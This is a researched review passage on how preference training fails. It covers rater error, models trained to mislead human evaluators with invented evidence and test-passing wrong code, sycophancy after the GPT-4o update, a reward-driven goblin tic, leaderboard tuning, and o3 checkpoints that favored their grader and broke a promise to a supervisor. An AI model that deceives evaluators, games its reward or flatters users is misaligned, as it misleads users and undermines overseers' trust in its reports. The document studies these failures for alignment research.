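Most of the gold scores described so far came from other models, so they couldn't show whether human raters are right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect models to become too capable for even experienced experts to assess reliably, and call this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. On this view, rater error still limits improvement after developers have dealt with reward-model error.

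### How more labels can make the ranking worse

Suppose a question has two candidate answers. One is correct but cautious, and the other is wrong but confident and well written. Raters pick the wrong one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's true lead in score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. A reward model fitted to votes on this pair would estimate the lead as follows:

| Votes | Chance that most votes favor the wrong answer | Typical 95% interval for its lead |
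|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | −0.80 to 1.61 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 0.28 to 0.53 |

The chance that the reward model ranks the correct answer first by luck is one in four with 11 votes and practically zero with 1,001. Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty wouldn't help, because hardly any uncertainty is left. With a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, optimal training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by about 58.

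If raters had picked the correct answer 60% of the time, the same numbers would mean steady progress towards the truth. The outcome depends on whether raters are right more than half the time on the kind of answer in question. Optimization makes answers that raters usually misjudge more common, because a policy that doesn't know the correct answer can still raise its reward by making a wrong one more convincing.

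### Training that fooled the evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect on real people. It used two tasks where the right answer was known. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote solutions to difficult coding problems.

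The researchers trained the models with PPO. For reading, they used a reward model fitted either to people's verdicts on such arguments or to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

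Thirty-five people with reading and question-answering experience had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

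| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

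Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On reading questions, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

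Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This control is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than optimization alone, caused the effect.

The time limits matter a great deal, though. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour, so the evaluators could not read the whole passage in three minutes. Even before training, they were only slightly better than chance. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five other people per question, who had no time limit. Careful human judgement can settle questions like these, so developers could pay to reduce rater error here. Rater error would permanently limit improvement only on questions that people cannot settle with any amount of time.

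Wen and colleagues' experiment shows a problem with using human approval to find where quality peaks. Their evaluators approved more answers after training, so a developer relying on them would have seen an improvement that hadn't happened. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by contrast, people eventually liked the over-optimized summaries less, which exposed the decline. Because Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, their experiment doesn't show where quality peaked.

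### Agreement and confident style

Earlier work had identified features that raise approval without making an answer better. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) for the finding that people tend to approve flawed answers written in an assertive style. According to Naveed and Fain's summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that preference data can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

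Experiments with newer assistants mostly confirm that people like agreement. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

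In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read answers about personal and work conflicts at five levels of validation. Quality ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or affirming ones, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. A reward model that predicted these ratings accurately would discourage the most extreme flattery.

Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without these instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. On a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the version without these instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

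People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. They rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about equally. Training on such ratings would therefore do little to make the model more sycophantic, but it would discourage the behavior that made it more accurate. The study doesn't show that people preferred false answers to true ones, since the policy questions had no single correct answer and the benchmark measured accuracy separately. The final emails were about equally good with every version.

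Raters may not notice errors of fact. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators often skimmed or looked for keywords, trusted fluent answers and had trouble spotting contradictions. Paying raters more for good work may not solve this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who viewed AI more favorably left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

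### What persuasion experiments imply for rating

Models can also change people's minds when told to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's opinions moved after they discussed political issues by text with either a model or a human persuader. Models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

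The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

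That last finding matters most for preference training. If raters judge an answer by reading it without checking its claims, a policy could earn approval by making more claims, whether or not they are true. But the study does not show that models can persuade raters of any claim, because it measured changes in opinion rather than mistakes in rating. The participants were giving their opinions on political issues, and it was not their job to find errors. They had no competing answer to compare, and the models had instructions to persuade. The result for shorter, slower messages suggests that raters might do better if answers contained fewer claims to check.

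### Critiques written by a model

Developers can also help raters. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and a piece of code and point out problems in the code. To get examples with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and optimized CriticGPT against it with PPO.

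Contractors preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The critic also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers were unreliable despite having a median of five years' experience with Python and spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, lacked knowledge of particular software libraries and faced some very difficult bugs.

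CriticGPT also helped find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones. When reviewers started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer invented ones. This improved judgement on a realistic task, but the experiment didn't train an assistant on the improved judgements, so it can't show how much further preference training could go before reward hacking made the assistant worse. The critic was itself trained on preferences, and under enough optimization it might learn to describe imaginary bugs convincingly. Having contractors plant bugs partly protects against this, because they can check whether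 a critique found them.

### Debate in front of human judges

Another way to help raters is to have two models argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. Researchers hope the model defending the truth can expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large human trial, with 507 people in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

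Participants chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% of the time afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Another group questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was right in half the cases, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

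In terms of the earlier example, moving from 41% to 58% is very valuable, because it crosses the point where adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right. But that point applies to each question separately, and an average of 58% can include many questions on which most people are still wrong. The comparison with a single adviser is also uncertain, because the group that saw debates started out less accurate and so had more room to improve. With about 100 people per experiment, the final gap of 9 points could also be due to chance.

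More confident participants were right more often. In the combined sample from the main debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of people chose correctly after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The best voting method gave confident verdicts more weight, and a developer could do the same in training. But this would backfire for answers that make people confidently wrong, as those from Wen and colleagues' reading model did after training.

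### Debate as a training reward

The trial with human judges did not train any models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did, but they used a weaker AI model as the judge. A Gemini model solved maths problems, a critic criticised each solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The same policy played both solver and critic, and was rewarded in each role for persuading the judge.

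The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. Some of the added stability may be because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. The judge's verdicts also matched the known answers for much longer with a critic, which fits the idea that the critic exposed errors the judge would otherwise have missed.

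Debate can be gamed like any other reward. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off explanations that might have helped. Human judges could have a similar weakness, since the number of claims predicted persuasion well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

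It is also unclear how long debate would keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but every method did worse as the model became stronger.

### Help that raters use badly

Raters who know that a model is usually right may agree with it for that reason alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The participants could question an OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. They were right 71% of the time after questioning it, so they would have done better to accept its direct answer every time.

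Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when a rater's judgement is most needed, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra time may not improve judgement if people use it to look for confirmation.

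Recchia and colleagues used models that were already old by 2025, but over-reliance also appeared in a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

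The researchers then tried ten forms of AI help for the raters. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that the assisted raters got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. This is the clearest case here of people and a model judging better together than either did alone. But as raters gained practice, even this form of help stopped working, and the forms that revealed more of the AI's opinion became harmful. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still improved the labels.

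These experiments don't show how much greater expertise or longer judging time would each help. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and the OpenAI reviewers, who worked slowly, were never compared with faster ones. The untimed answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task suggest that time and several independent opinions can help a lot when the rater has the evidence. They would help less when the rater lacks the knowledge to use it, as with the unfamiliar software libraries.

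### When disagreement averages out

Adding raters helps if they disagree because each one sometimes makes a careless mistake. Among Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, taking the majority verdict of the five or so people who checked each sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The gap between 80.6% and 90% suggests that some sentences misled most of the people who checked them, and more votes would not correct those verdicts. Ties and mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of the gap.

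Experts can also disagree on questions that have a right answer but no easy way to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Many methods for assisting raters break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those may still be judgement calls on which experts disagree. Breaking up the question helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. A majority of experts can also be wrong, especially if they trained in the same field and share its assumptions.

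Other disagreements reflect different preferences rather than errors. Suppose 60% of raters are beginners, who prefer a step-by-step explanation to a short answer nine times out of ten, and 40% are experts, who prefer the short answer just as often. The explanation wins 58% of all comparisons. A reward model without information about the user gives it the higher score, and enough optimization produces the explanation for everyone, including the experts, who would reject it 90% of the time. More comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't fix this, but a reward that took the user's experience into account could satisfy both groups.

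Sometimes no single score can represent the majority's preferences. For example, if three equal groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if people had no preference among them.

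Developers can tell random disagreement between raters from consistent disagreement by showing the same raters some pairs of responses twice. If raters often reverse their own choices, much of the disagreement is noise, and more votes will reduce it. If they repeat their choices but differ from one another, the developer has to find out whether some of them have the facts wrong or whether they want different things from an assistant.

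## What deployed assistants show

The raters in those experiments each judged a few answers under controlled conditions. Deployed assistants show the results of training at full scale, with hundreds of millions of users and several rewards combined. But the public evidence is mostly developers' accounts of what went wrong and test scores for finished models, so it shows little about where quality peaks during training.

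### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

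OpenAI normally tests many small changes to training one at a time, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for release. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

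An invented example shows how changes that look fine separately can fail together. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$, the combined scores are

$$\text{honest: } 1 - 0.5w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.8 + 0.1w$$

The honest answer scores higher as long as $w$, the weight on user feedback, is below one third. If three changes each move 15% of the weight to user feedback, any one of them would be harmless alone, but together they raise $w$ to 45%, and training starts to favor flattery.

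OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results, released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

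The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators also approved more answers after training, even though accuracy barely changed.

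OpenAI saw within two days of wider use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. So people noticed the fault, even though users in the A/B tests had seemed to like the model.

A shorter first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. This could explain the difference. A warm, supportive answer may deserve a thumbs-up the first time, but praise for every idea soon becomes worthless, and a rating of a single answer doesn't measure that. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would help with flattery that people tire of but not with errors they never discover.

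The episode is good evidence that rater error can affect a major assistant, but weaker evidence about overoptimization, because OpenAI published no results from intermediate stages of training. Quality may have risen and then fallen, or the new mix of rewards may have favored worse answers from the start. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with a version of the update without the thumbs-up reward.

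### A reward that favored goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a faulty reward whose effects were much easier to count. The company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

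The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, which came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

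The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

A creature metaphor can suit a playful personality, so rewarding it might look reasonable to someone reading one answer. The fault becomes obvious only when the same joke recurs across answers. Raychev and colleagues' judge missed a repeated opening line for a similar reason.

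The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, for which it had been rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI later used some of the models' own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given, and it thinks this reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be appropriate.

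OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to telling the model in Codex not to mention them unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

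The case is encouraging about diagnosis, because developers who suspect a particular feature can compare the reward for answers with and without it. This takes fairly little work and applies to any reward. The case is less encouraging about repair, because removing the reward does not undo what earlier models learned from it or remove their answers from the training data. Even though "goblin" is much easier to search for than false confidence or a missing caveat, it took about four months from the first clear signs to the removal of the personality.

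OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human preferences or from an AI judge, so the case can't show which kind of error was responsible. The case also doesn't show that the answers became less useful overall.

### Training that made o3 more sensitive to its grader

A model can pick up a habit like this by trial and error, without representing how its answers are scored. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

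The checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's abilities, without safety training. Because the run did not use preference training, the study is only indirect evidence about what training on human preferences does.

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers taught two copies of a model different things about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing, for example, an OpenAI grader that rewarded double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. They fine-tuned the other on documents with these preferences swapped.

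Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with double quotes when the documents describe the grader as preferring them, and $R_2$ the share when the documents describe users as preferring them. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. The opposing preference is essential because, in early experiments without it, models treated one authority's liking for a style as evidence that the others liked it too, so a change in style didn't show whose preference the model was following.

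The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over an invented EU law. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, the gap between how much the models followed each one changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

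A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and breaking it to complete the task. This time the documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, with OpenAI's leadership wanting the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with $\Delta$ worked out from the rounded percentages:

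| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents mainly showed that it would keep its word if it thought the grader wanted that. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

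Højmark and colleagues also studied two open models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference in the test of one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so reward hacking on one kind of task may make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences in general.

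The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The result still matters for predictions about preference training, because Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. A policy that models its grader could find the grader's errors sooner than it would by trial and error. It could also behave well on whatever it recognizes as a test, which would make the decline in quality harder to measure. Nobody has yet shown that preference training alone has this effect.

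### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Leaderboards based on users' votes give developers another reason to optimize for what people like at first sight. In April 2025, the best-known one, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), said Meta should have made it clearer that a Llama 4 model on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, it claimed that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, as Willison also recorded. The downloadable version was different. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

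LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It placed 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The news site AiNews reports that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models, that this one was optimized for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "experimental". LMArena later changed its rules.

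The gap in ranking suggests that tuning for preference can win many votes, but it does not show that the tuned version was worse. People who want a pleasant conversation may have had good reasons to prefer it, and a proper comparison would need both versions' scores on accuracy and other tasks. The episode is therefore better evidence that votes are a poor measure of general quality than that quality had started to decline.

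Testing many versions can also raise a score without any tuning. Suppose a developer enters 20 equally good versions and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Picking the version with that rating is best-of-$n$ selection applied to whole models, though Meta's reply doesn't establish that the company chose its entry this way.

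### Lower sycophancy in newer models

Developers have since reported large reductions in sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

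The fixed test is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model to improve a similar score. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations is more convincing, although it also depends on how well the grader recognizes sycophancy. An obvious compliment is easier to detect than a well-argued answer that leaves out an unwelcome fact.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on its measures of sycophancy. For these measures, one Claude model played the user in long conversations and another graded the result, with people checking a sample. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automatic classifier on real conversations where people sought guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, 38% in those about spirituality.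 The classifier's criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

Anthropic then looked for what triggered the sycophantic answers. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* gives two examples: users criticizing Claude's first assessment and users supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic wrote similar artificial scenarios about relationships. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against a description of ideal behavior. To test the result, Anthropic gave newer models earlier conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and Anthropic reports that the improvement extended beyond relationships.

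This is the clearest example here of fixing a model's failures through something close to preference training. The scenarios targeted situations where the model was known to fail, as fresh feedback should, and the grader judged answers by a written standard instead of by whether the user liked them. However, Claude graded the training answers and an automatic classifier measured sycophancy in use, so both may have missed the same subtle failures. The result also comes from comparing two finished models, so it isn't evidence about whether further training on the same reward would have kept helping.

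Tests by other organizations had more mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and was somewhat concerned about sycophancy and misuse with every model except o3. The o3 training checkpoints had been very sensitive to their grader, so a model can apparently have that problem and still avoid sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's more recent experiment, GPT-5.4-mini resisted a user's wrong answers much more often when instructed to be objective than it did by default, so it was able to resist them more often than it normally did.

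Broader measures have also improved in 2026. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit, which covers much more than sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, with a correction for length:

| Model | Score before correction | Average length (characters) | Score after correction |
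|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

Scores rose while answers became about 17% shorter, so the gain can't come from the padding seen in the rubric experiments. A rubric still determines the score, but the usual reward hacks can't easily improve coverage and shorten answers at the same time.

OpenAI also found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. It cautions readers to weigh its alignment results against remaining failures and signs that models detect when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues' findings are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

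### Why preference training can't get the credit

These improvements show that assistants as a whole have kept getting better, but not that preference training caused it, because developers change many things between models. OpenAI says Astra's alignment improvements ranged from how it chose pretraining data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its sycophancy reward, and even Opus 4.7 may have differed from Opus 4.6 in more than its special training on relationship advice.

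An assistant can improve overall even while preference training makes it worse. Suppose better pretraining and verifiable rewards add 12 points to its quality score, while preference training, continued past the point where it helps, subtracts 2. Outsiders see a 10-point improvement and may conclude that preference training still works. They would see the same improvement if preference training had added 4 points and everything else 6.

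OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the test questions, graders and policies change. Sycophancy scores from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company uses its own test conversations and its own definition of sycophancy.

A direct test would train several copies of one model with the same data and compute, changing only the strength or duration of the preference reward. Independent experts with enough time to check the answers would then judge copies from every stage. OpenAI may have some of this evidence, because it tests individual changes before combining them. But the GPT-4o update shows that separate tests can miss the effects of combining changes.

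## What researchers have predicted and how the predictions fared

No test of that kind has been published. People who train assistants have seen results their employers never released, so their judgement deserves some weight. They can still be wrong, and several of their predictions are now old enough to check.

### A guess about ensembles

In 2022, after Gao and colleagues posted a summary of their overoptimization paper online, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better together than one with 100 million. One of the authors, probably Leo Gao, guessed that the ensemble would do "a lot worse" if its members differed only in how their training data was split or ordered. His reason was that ensembling didn't seem to work very well, though he hadn't run many experiments with it. He suspected a fancier method might work well.

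Ensembles later did better than that reason suggests. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seeds, yet the ensembles still beat a single model the size of one member. Larger reward models also raise the peak, though, so one model ten times as large is much harder to beat, and the guess itself may still be right. The remark about fancier versions has held up well, because Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

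Gao and colleagues predicted that fresh feedback would reduce overoptimization but leave the ordinary noise in the scores. Overoptimization did shrink in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but the researchers didn't check separately whether the noise remained.

Another disagreement from 2022 remains unresolved. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. A reader argued that with a very good reward model the gold reward should rise too, because the two models' scores would nearly match. The author suspected instead that the extra proxy reward came from exploiting the reward model and would disappear as reward models improved. The answer matters in practice because the KL penalty is, according to Lambert, developers' main tool against overoptimization.

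### Tasks too hard for people to judge

In February 2023, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, predicted that RLHF would start to fail on tasks too hard for people to judge. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argued that models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate doesn't keep up.

In the closest test so far, Wen and colleagues found that preference training made wrong answers more convincing. But the tasks were ones that people can do, and the evaluators were short of time, so the failure Leike described can evidently occur well before tasks exceed human ability.

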